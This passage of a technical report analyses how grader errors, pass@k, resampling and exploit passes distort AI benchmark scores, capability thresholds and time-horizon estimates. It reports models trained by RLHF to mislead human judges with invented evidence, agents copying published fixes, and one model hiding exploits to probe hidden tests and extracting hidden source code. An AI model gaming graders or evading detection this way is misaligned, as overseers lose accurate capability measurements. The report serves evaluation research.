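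Model judges have the same weakness. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in math, general knowledge and logic, then had each model judge answers from all 15 without a reference answer. On math, Qwen2.5-72B had a false-positive rate of 32% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on answers from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison covers only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone are unlikely to explain why the stronger model's errors were harder to spot.

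Harder problems made judges reject more correct answers. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems their own solution may be wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges caught.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between models to the kinds of errors they make. A weak model's solution may contradict itself halfway through, which a judge can easily detect. A strong model's solution may miss a case early on but follow consistently from that mistake, so it looks sound. In a separate check, a model judge found fewer surface errors, such as contradictions, in stronger models' solutions.

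Apart from GPT-4o, the 15 models had at most 72 billion parameters, but the pattern also held for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5, a current judge, was far more lenient toward solar-cell answers from the system with database access than toward those from the text-only systems.

If the grader returns a score, evaluators can partly fix this by adjusting the pass mark for each model. They can't do this with a test suite that returns only pass or fail. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, models trained to score answers. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them accepted more wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from its 8B version. When Iyengar set the mark separately for each version, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, that number fell to 9.

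The errors used to measure an FPR should therefore come from the model under test. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues against using synthetic errors or another model's errors. Iyengar advises remeasuring the error rates whenever the model changes.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

In a biology test, Fiedler treated Qwen 2.5 7B as an older model with human labels and Gemma 3 12B as a new model without any, and used Qwen's error rates to correct both scores. Gemma answered 76.6% of the questions correctly, but its corrected score was 24.4%. The correction put Gemma far behind Qwen, although Gemma was actually ahead.

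The error rates of the judge, Mistral Large, show what went wrong:

| Subject | Model answering | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gemma 3 12B | 74.6% | 65.2% |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Engineering | Gemma 3 12B | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Engineering | Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 20.4% |

If an evaluator corrects model A's score with model B's error rates, the result is off by:

error = [θ_A·(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − θ_A)·(FPR_A − FPR_B)] / (TPR_B − FPR_B)

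For Gemma in biology, the two terms in the square brackets are about −18.5 and +1.1 points. Dividing their sum by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives an error of about −46 points, close to the observed −52. Most of the error comes from the TPR, because the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's. The correction therefore treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong.

In engineering, the main difference was in the false-positive rate. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but it was 9.3 points under the raw verdicts and 20.8 after correction with the borrowed rates. The correction made the comparison worse in both subjects.

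The design of the test may explain some of the TPR gap. The judges read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. If Gemma more often reached the right letter through poor reasoning, the judges may have been right to reject that reasoning, but their rejections still counted as wrongful.

Checking whether the judge is equally accurate on both models only partly protects against errors from sharing the rates. In math, the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, but sharing the rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6 points behind) when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

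### Counting a task as solved if any attempt passes

Some evaluations let a model try each task k times and count the task as solved if at least one attempt passes, a measure called pass@k. Suppose the model never solves a certain task, but each wrong attempt passes with probability φ. One attempt fails with probability 1 − φ, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − φ)^k. The evaluation therefore records the task as solved with probability:

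1 − (1 − φ)^k

| Chance that a wrong attempt passes | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | 100% |

A grader that seems very accurate on single attempts can therefore produce a nearly meaningless pass@50, because pass@50 counts a task as solved if any attempt passes. If the evaluator instead averages over all attempts, as Epoch AI does for DeepSWE, the expected pass rate on this task stays at 2% regardless of the number of attempts.

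The table can overstate the problem for a whole benchmark, because φ differs between tasks. Suppose 2% of the unsolved tasks have tests that accept every wrong attempt and the other 98% have tests that accept none. The average φ is again 2%, but pass@k counts only 2% of these tasks as solved at any k. Real benchmarks fall between this case and one where φ is the same for every task. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the FPR of the public tests was zero on most tasks and much higher on a few. To predict pass@k, an evaluator needs to know how the FPR varies between tasks.

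Real successes are also spread unevenly across problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 math problems. Iyengar put the share of problems it solves at least once in ten tries at 61%, compared with the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard. The share is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. On those 44, more attempts mostly add chances for a wrong answer to pass.

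### Trying again until something passes

Developers also use graders to choose an answer. The model keeps trying until an attempt passes, and then submits that attempt. On a given task, an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability θ·TPR, and incorrect but accepted with probability (1 − θ)·FPR. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is therefore:

θ·TPR / (θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR)

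This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that at least one answer passes, but an answer that passes on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

Take a grader with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 25%, and a model that is right 20% of the time:

| Attempts allowed | Something passes | Submitted answer is correct | Correct share of submitted answers |
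|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 46% | 50% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |

Resampling raises this model's real success rate from 20% to 50% but can't raise it further. Anyone who looks only at the grader's verdicts will believe that the model solves everything.

Stroebl and colleagues demonstrated this ceiling with real programs. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP, selected those that passed the original tests, and checked them with the EvalPlus tests. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because GPT-4o's success rate on one attempt was higher than the share of their passing programs that were correct.

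One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded each number down to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. If the team had used those tests for both selecting and scoring, they would have counted this program as correct and missed the ceiling.

The formula holds for one task at a time. Across a benchmark, passes on later attempts are less likely to be correct, because the easy tasks tend to pass early and leave mostly hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues describe 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. They set the FPR at 25% and the TPR at 100%. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the task is probably a hard one, and a pass on the second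 attempt is correct only 58% of the time. If the second also fails, a pass on the third is correct 42% of the time.

Stopping early can therefore be best even when attempts are free. The team let models try up to 200 times per task and gave one point for a correct answer. When they subtracted four points for a wrong answer that passed, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. With a ten-point penalty, the best limit in their mathematical model was zero attempts for almost every language model.

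Weaker models can still come close to stronger ones when the grader catches more of their mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard answers it judged wrong on 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5. This result and the HumanEval result both fit the formula, since a lower FPR raises the ceiling and a lower θ lowers it.

Adding judges raises the ceiling only if it lowers the ratio of FPR to TPR. Iyengar compared a single verdict with a majority of nine, drawing the judge for each verdict at random from a pool of eight. On a set of 500 math problems, the majority accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5% vs. 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% vs. 50.7%), so the ceiling did not improve. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level science questions, the majority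 accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the share of questions with a correct final answer rose by 4.8 points when the model had 64 attempts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in graders used for training, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

### Training a model against a grader

Resampling only selects attempts that a grader accepts, while training makes the model produce more of them. If the grader accepts some wrong answers, training rewards those too.

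Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on human graders in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model.

The team trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, as a simple substitute for human ratings.

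Thirty-five paid judges then had three minutes to assess each answer, and ten paid students had ten minutes to assess each program. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Human FPR before | Human FPR after | Rise in human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
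| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. The false-positive rates compare only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a different mix of questions. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

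After training, the question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas before training they usually failed the first test.

When Wen and colleagues trained the model with a reward for actual correctness, it misled people far less often and its accuracy improved, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may be different with current models or careful expert review.

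Later research has looked more at automatic graders, which developers now widely use as a source of reward. Some judges accept even replies with no content, and deliberate searches find more weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* reports that researchers who searched for text a given judge would accept raised its false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review treats this as an upper bound. With more realistic additions to an answer, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for Qwen- and Gemma-based ones.

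Test suites also allow this kind of learning. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to produce a wrong patch that would pass the tests for each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks used in training. This succeeded on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 25% of the R2E-Gym tasks. Across 134 submissions to the Verified leaderboard, models scored about 14 points higher on the vulnerable tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult.

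That gap could exist even if training never taught the models to exploit weak tests, because lenient tests also accept more honest mistakes, which raises scores on the vulnerable tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the same model's false-positive rate before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did with human graders.

### Exploit passes

Exploit passes are the extreme case. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, calls them reward hacking, which it defines as using a loophole to complete a task without showing the ability the task was meant to measure. It now scores such attempts as zero and requires a full record of the agent's actions for every passing attempt on its leaderboard.

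The FPR depends on a model's tendency to use exploits as well as on what it gets wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 25% of a model's ordinary wrong attempts. If the model uses an exploit on 20% of the tasks it would otherwise fail, and the exploit always works, the FPR rises to 20% + 80% × 25%, or 40%. An equally capable model that never uses exploits still has an FPR of 25% on the same tests.

Some exploit passes contain working code because the agent copied the published fix for an old bug. Such copying has been common on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, an AI code editor company, used an auditing agent to review Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs. The model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of them. Datacurve found much lower shares for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the audits used different set-ups and methods, so the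 increase does not prove a trend.

Opus's scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' version history and restricted internet access. But the 63% doesn't measure how much of the original score was false, because a model may copy a fix that it could have written itself. After Dan and colleagues revised Pro, one model could no longer access the source of the solutions it had copied, but it still passed about two thirds of the tasks on which it had copied them. Rerunning the evaluation with the loophole closed is therefore more informative than subtracting every suspicious pass.

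Other developers report few exploits once they close known loopholes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models from the company Poolside, says that all four of its agentic benchmarks could be exploited through leaked version history or web searches. Poolside removed the leaked history, then checked its runs for exploits with a model judge and by hand. It found no significant exploitation, but it built the judge to detect those methods, so the judge could have missed others.

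The frequency also depends on what an audit counts:

- *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its commands show the purpose. Blocked and reversed attempts count too. Model judges read every run, and people checked each finding.
- *SWE-Marathon* (2026) had a model judge give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, and 0.85 or more means that the submitted work contains a deliberate bypass of the grader.
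- *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks and no failed ones. It defines the "integrity gap" as the share of passes that a model did not earn, and separates clear exploits from passes where the evidence of exploitation is insufficient.

Suppose a model passes 300 of 1,000 attempts. It tries an exploit in 60 attempts, and 30 of those pass. An audit of all attempts would find exploits in 6% of them, while an audit of passes would find exploits in 10%. If the model could have solved 20 of those 30 tasks without the exploit, closing the loophole would lower its score by only one percentage point.

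## What wrong passes do to a decision at a capability threshold

A capability threshold turns a score into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a developer has said it will strengthen safeguards if a model passes 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. Models that score 49% and 51% then get different treatment, even if the difference comes from a few wrong passes.

### How far wrong passes lower the line

Call the line τ, and suppose the grader accepts every correct attempt and a fixed share of the incorrect ones. The general formula for the pass rate then gives the true success rate at which a model is expected to reach the line:

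θ = (τ − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

| Line τ on the pass rate | Reached at θ with FPR 5% | FPR 10% | FPR 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 73.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 11.1% | Below zero |

Wrong passes distort low thresholds most, because a model near a low threshold makes many incorrect attempts that could pass. With an FPR of 10%, a model reaches a 20% threshold by solving only about 11% of the tasks. With an FPR of 25%, roughly what Yao and colleagues' audit implies for five coding benchmarks, a model that solves nothing would still exceed that threshold. This is a problem for early warnings, which need low thresholds.

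If the grader also rejects some correct work, the denominator becomes TPR − FPR, and a model can reach the threshold too late instead of too early. With a grader that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 30% of incorrect ones, a model reaches a 50% threshold when it is right only 33% of the time, but doesn't reach an 80% threshold until it is right 83% of the time.

### Why more tasks do not help

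Evaluators usually respond to a close result by running more tasks. That reduces chance variation, but it leaves the grader's bias in place. Take a model with a true success rate of 46% and a line at 50%. With an FPR of 10%, its expected pass rate is 46% + 54% × 10%, or 51.4%. The table gives the chance that it scores 50% or more, assuming one attempt per task and independent results:

| Tasks | Perfect grader | Grader with FPR 10% |
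|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 82% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | Over 99% |

Adding tasks makes the wrong decision rarer with a perfect grader but nearly certain with the imperfect one, because the score converges on 51.4%.

### A test that moves the line

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, the simplest remedy is to move the threshold by as much as the grader's errors shift the score. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a statistical test for certifying that a model's share of bad answers is below a limit α, using a model judge and a small set of human labels. In that paper, a "positive" is an answer that the judge flags as bad. For a dangerous capability, successes are what must stay rare, so the same test works with TPR and FPR as used in this report and α as a limit on the true success rate.

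The test runs as follows:

1. People label a small calibration sample, and the evaluator estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from it.
2. The evaluator moves the limit from α to L = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α, the pass rate that a model exactly at the limit would be expected to get.
3. The evaluator subtracts a margin for chance. To keep the risk of clearing a model that is at the limit to 5%, the margin is 1.645 standard errors.
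4. The judge marks a large set of answers. If the pass rate is below the cut-off, the evaluator concludes that the model is under the limit.

With n judged answers, m₁ correct calibration answers and m₀ incorrect ones, the cut-off is:

cut-off = L − 1.645·√[L(1 − L)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀]

The last two terms cover the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, so a small calibration sample makes the test more cautious.

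Suppose the limit is 50%, the judge has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, and it marks 1,000 answers. People have labeled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The moved limit is 52.5%, and subtracting the margin of 4.0 points gives a cut-off of 48.5%.

The margin reduces the test's power, meaning its chance of clearing a model that is under the limit. The table compares this test with one that uses only the 200 human labels and with a hypothetical one in which the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. All three clear a model at the limit about 5% of the time.

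| True success rate | Chance of clearing: human labels alone | Judge, estimated error rates | Judge, known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 52% | 67% | 94% |
| 40% | 89% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the "Oracle Gap". They proved that a test with estimated rates always has less power than one with known rates when the judged set is large. They also derived the condition under which adding the judge beats using the human labels alone. For a model close to the limit, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be about 85% accurate if the limit is 50%, 89% if it is 20%, and 96% if it is 5%. Wrong passes therefore affect decisions most when the limit is low, and correcting for them then also requires the most accurate judge.

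In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, the test kept wrongful certification at about 5%. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power, especially with poor judges, though none matched a test with known error rates. The abstract states that this error is controlled in finite samples, but the theorem allows it to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. The guarantee is weak with only a handful of calibration labels, as the paper acknowledges.

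The test assumes a model is over the limit until the data show otherwise. An evaluator who instead requires proof that a model is over the limit would add the margin, which raises the cut-off in the example to 56.5%. A pass rate between 48.5% and 56.5% supports neither conclusion, so the outcome depends on where the rule places the burden of proof. A developer should decide that before seeing the score.

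### How wrong passes stretch a time horizon

To estimate time horizons, METR models the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each model. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

q-horizon = h·(1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6. The curve is shallow, so the predicted success rate is still about 20% on tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon.

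Now suppose the grader accepts every correct attempt and also a constant share FPR of the incorrect ones. The measured success rate is FPR + (1 − FPR)·success. It equals q when true success is (q − FPR)/(1 − FPR), the same expression as for a line on the pass rate. Putting that into the horizon formula gives:

measured q-horizon = h·((1 − q)/(q − FPR))^(1/β)

Dividing by the true q-horizon leaves a simple factor:

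stretch = (q / (q − FPR))^(1/β)

| FPR | 50% horizon, β = 0.6 | 80% horizon, β = 0.6 | 50% horizon, β = 1 | 80% horizon, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | × 1.19 | × 1.11 | × 1.11 | × 1.07 |
| 10% | × 1.45 | × 1.25 | × 1.25 | × 1.14 |
| 25% | × 3.17 | × 1.87 | × 2.00 | × 1.45 |
| 40% | × 14.6 | × 3.17 | × 5.00 | × 2.00 |

At β = 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 10%, a true 50% horizon of 8 hours would be measured as 11.6 hours. If the false-positive rate reaches 50%, the measured success curve never falls to 50%, so the measured 50% horizon is infinite. The 80% horizon is less sensitive to false positives, as is a threshold set at a high pass rate, because there are fewer failures to wrongly pass.

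The table shows where the inflated success rate crosses 50% and 80%. METR's fitted curve can cross those levels at different task lengths, because it must fall toward zero on very long tasks while the inflated data level off at the FPR. This mismatch makes the fitted slope shallower. For tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1/55 of the true horizon to 55 times it, with β = 0.6 and an FPR of 10%, refitting the curve multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.7 and the 80% horizon by only about 1.2. METR (2026) warns that with a two-parameter curve, better results on long tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

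Wrong passes on long tasks lengthen the 50% horizon, but wrong passes on very short tasks may shorten it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. The change only added successes, but it made the fitted curve steeper.

### How this compares with other errors in the horizon

METR's confidence intervals for time horizons often span a factor of two in each direction, which is much more than a 10% false-positive rate would lengthen the measured horizon. But the intervals don't account for wrong passes, because they come from resampling tasks and attempts with their recorded results. If a weak grader has wrongly passed an attempt, every resample that includes the attempt repeats the error.

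Other sources of error are at least as large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical spread between people, shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. A constant false-positive rate also wouldn't change the doubling time if β stayed the same, because it would multiply every horizon by the same factor. If stronger models' mistakes are harder to detect, as Iyengar found on short programs, the factor is larger for those models and the trend looks too steep.

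How much wrong passes lengthen a model's time horizon also depends on where the model sits on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Where difficulty is this flat, a small rise in the pass rate moves the 50% point a long way, as it would with a very low β.

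A few long tasks can have a similar influence. Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excludes publicly available tasks. METR traces most of the difference to high scores on RE-Bench, which contributes only five machine-learning research tasks to the suite. Those scores appear genuine, but wrong passes on as few tasks could have moved the horizon as much.

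According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR checks for exploits by using language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then check before any score is changed. In January 2026, when METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, it also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored (METR, 2026). These checks should catch exploits better than honest mistakes that the scoring code misses, because an honest mistake leaves nothing suspicious in the record.

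### GPT-5.6 Sol

In the clearest case so far, METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

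The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of flagged attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting attempts that used an exploit as failures is probably too harsh, because it assumes that the model would have failed every time without the exploit. When Dan and colleagues closed the loophole on SWE-Bench Pro, a model that had copied solutions still passed about two thirds of the affected tasks. Counting such attempts as successes assumes that the model would always have succeeded without the exploit, and METR had no evidence for that.

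Discarding wrong passes is neutral only if the remaining attempts are representative. They weren't, because discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. As a result, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.6's, a constant FPR of about 43% would produce a difference that large. This is only a rough estimate, because Sol's exploits were probably not spread evenly over the tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

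METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still had to judge whether Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It concluded that Sol did not, because it did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research and development. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

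That reasoning is fairly robust to wrong passes. If the other benchmarks contained some, Sol's true scores were lower than reported, which makes it less likely that the model was over the threshold. The reasoning is more vulnerable to errors in the other direction, such as tests that reject correct work or a model that did not show its full ability. The trend is also weaker evidence than a measurement, because a threshold is supposed to detect models that depart from the trend.

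METR's standard method gave Sol a figure of 11.3 hours, which would not have looked alarming by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that this was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But Sol would have triggered a rule set at, say, 40 hours under either alternative method, though not under the standard one.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

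### Models before and after Sol

Exploits had complicated the measurement before Sol. Smith, in an AI-generated article on gentic.news, puts GPT-5.4's preliminary horizon at about 5.7 hours with exploit attempts counted as failures, and reports that the model's high score appeared to come from gaming the evaluation. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public page in April 2026. GPT-5.5, the next model, was among those the page listed as having no published horizon.

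In METR's larger November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Longer tasks raise the ceiling that made Sol's higher figures meaningless. Human scoring avoids the weaknesses of automatic tests, but it is slow and has errors of its own.

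Exploits may also be getting rarer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the report is right, the three ways of scoring flagged attempts should give closer results. In its evaluation of Sol, METR found the model's open misbehavior partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse tendencies. But METR also warned that a sharp drop in such behavior in future models might mean they had learned to avoid detection. A hidden exploit is worse for a score than a flagged one because no reviewer will re-score it.

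OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related behavior, verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how an evaluator will grade or reward it. A model that reasons this way can more easily find an exploit, though the reasoning is not itself an exploit. The card also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### How scores enter risk judgments

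A fixed pass-rate threshold is only one way to connect a score to a decision. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench more loosely, alongside other evaluations, so an inflated SWE-bench score would not have settled the risk level by itself.

METR relied more directly on a horizon when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model. It estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) and said this was in line with the trend. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement in terms of automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control.

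Wrong passes matter less when the verdict is that a model is below a dangerous capability level, as here, than when the verdict is that it is above one. They mostly lengthen the estimated time horizon, so removing them would tend to move the estimate further below any dangerous level. If METR had announced that a model exceeded a threshold, someone would first have to rule out wrong passes as the reason.

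*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, concluded that using the model for attacks could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems. Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking scenarios. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the grader had accepted 10% of both models' failed attempts, the true rates would be about 54% and 19%, a larger gap than reported. Wrong passes could explain the rise only if the grader accepted a much larger share of GPT-6 Astra's failures than of Sol's.

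GPT-6 Astra also succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. As with any pass@k result, wrong passes can inflate that figure more than they inflate the average.

### Do wrong passes make up for under-elicitation?

A possible defense of lenient graders is that they help offset under-elicitation, which lowers capability scores. Poor instructions, missing tools or too few tokens can keep a model from showing its full ability. METR tries to limit this problem by choosing and adjusting the agent software on a separate set of tasks and by checking whether the model had enough tokens.

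Wrong passes can offset a test set-up that under-elicits a model's capability. Suppose a model could solve 50% of the tasks but solves only 44% in the test. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the expected pass rate is 44% + 56% × 10% = 49.6%, close to the 50% it could solve.

The match is an accident of the numbers. The table shows what happens if poor elicitation costs every model the same 12% of its true ability:

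| True ability | Elicited ability | FPR needed to cancel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 44.0% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 32.4% |

No single FPR gives the right score for all three models. An FPR that gives the right score for the 50% model puts the 20% model about 6 points too high and the 80% model about 6 points too low. The errors from false passes and from elicitation are also unrelated. The FPR depends on the tests and the kind of mistakes a model makes, while elicitation depends on the agent software, the instructions and the time the evaluator spends on them. In the example, a better set-up would raise the pass rate to 55% without any change in the model.

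Even when the totals agree, the model gets credit for faulty work on about 6% of the tasks and fails a different 6% that it could have solved. An evaluator who looks through the passes to see what the model can do will draw the wrong conclusions about both groups.

The argument is still useful as a warning about partial repairs. If the evaluator strengthens the tests but doesn't change the set-up, the score in the example falls from 49.6% to 44% and becomes less accurate. That would be worse for a decision about a dangerous capability, because the model could reach 50% once somebody else prompted it properly. Evaluators who tighten their tests near a threshold should therefore check elicitation at the same time.

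### Whether an upward error is the safer one

Some evaluators may accept wrong passes near a threshold because they think a false alarm does less harm than a missed one. A false alarm means some delay and extra safeguards for the developer. After a missed alarm, the developer could release a dangerous model, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Feng and colleagues likewise give the two errors unequal weight in their test, fixing the risk of certifying an unreliable model at 5% and accepting that some reliable ones will fail.

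A cut-off that isn't adjusted for the judge's errors can give this kind of protection. In the earlier example, where the judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, an evaluator who ignored those errors would use a cut-off of about 47.4%. A model exactly at the 50% limit would then be cleared only about once in 1,600 evaluations. But a model with a true success rate of 44% would be cleared only half the time, compared with 67% after adjustment.

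But the protection also depends on how often the judge fails correct answers. If the judge had a TPR of 80%, the model at the limit would have an expected pass rate of 45%, and the same cut-off would clear it about 94% of the time. Evaluators who haven't measured both error rates can't assume that a lenient grader overstates a model's score.

An upward error is also dangerous when the score measures something people will rely on for protection. For example, an organization that trusts an inflated score for security patches may leave real flaws open. The same danger applies to the share of bad answers, which Feng and colleagues study, because a judge that misses harmful replies makes a model look safer than it is.

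An inflated score for an older model can hide a real advance in a newer one. Suppose the old model solves 40% of the tasks and the tests accept 25% of its wrong solutions, while the new model solves 50% and the tests accept 10% of its wrong solutions. Both score 55%, so an evaluator would see no progress even though the new model solves a quarter more tasks. METR's verdicts on Sol and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both relied on comparisons with earlier models, so this error could undermine them, even though wrong passes in the new model's own score would not have.

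There are strong reasons for caution near a threshold, but wrong passes are a poor safety margin because their number changes with the model and the tests. A developer that wants a 10-point margin can set the threshold at 40% instead of 50%, then correct the score for the errors it has measured.
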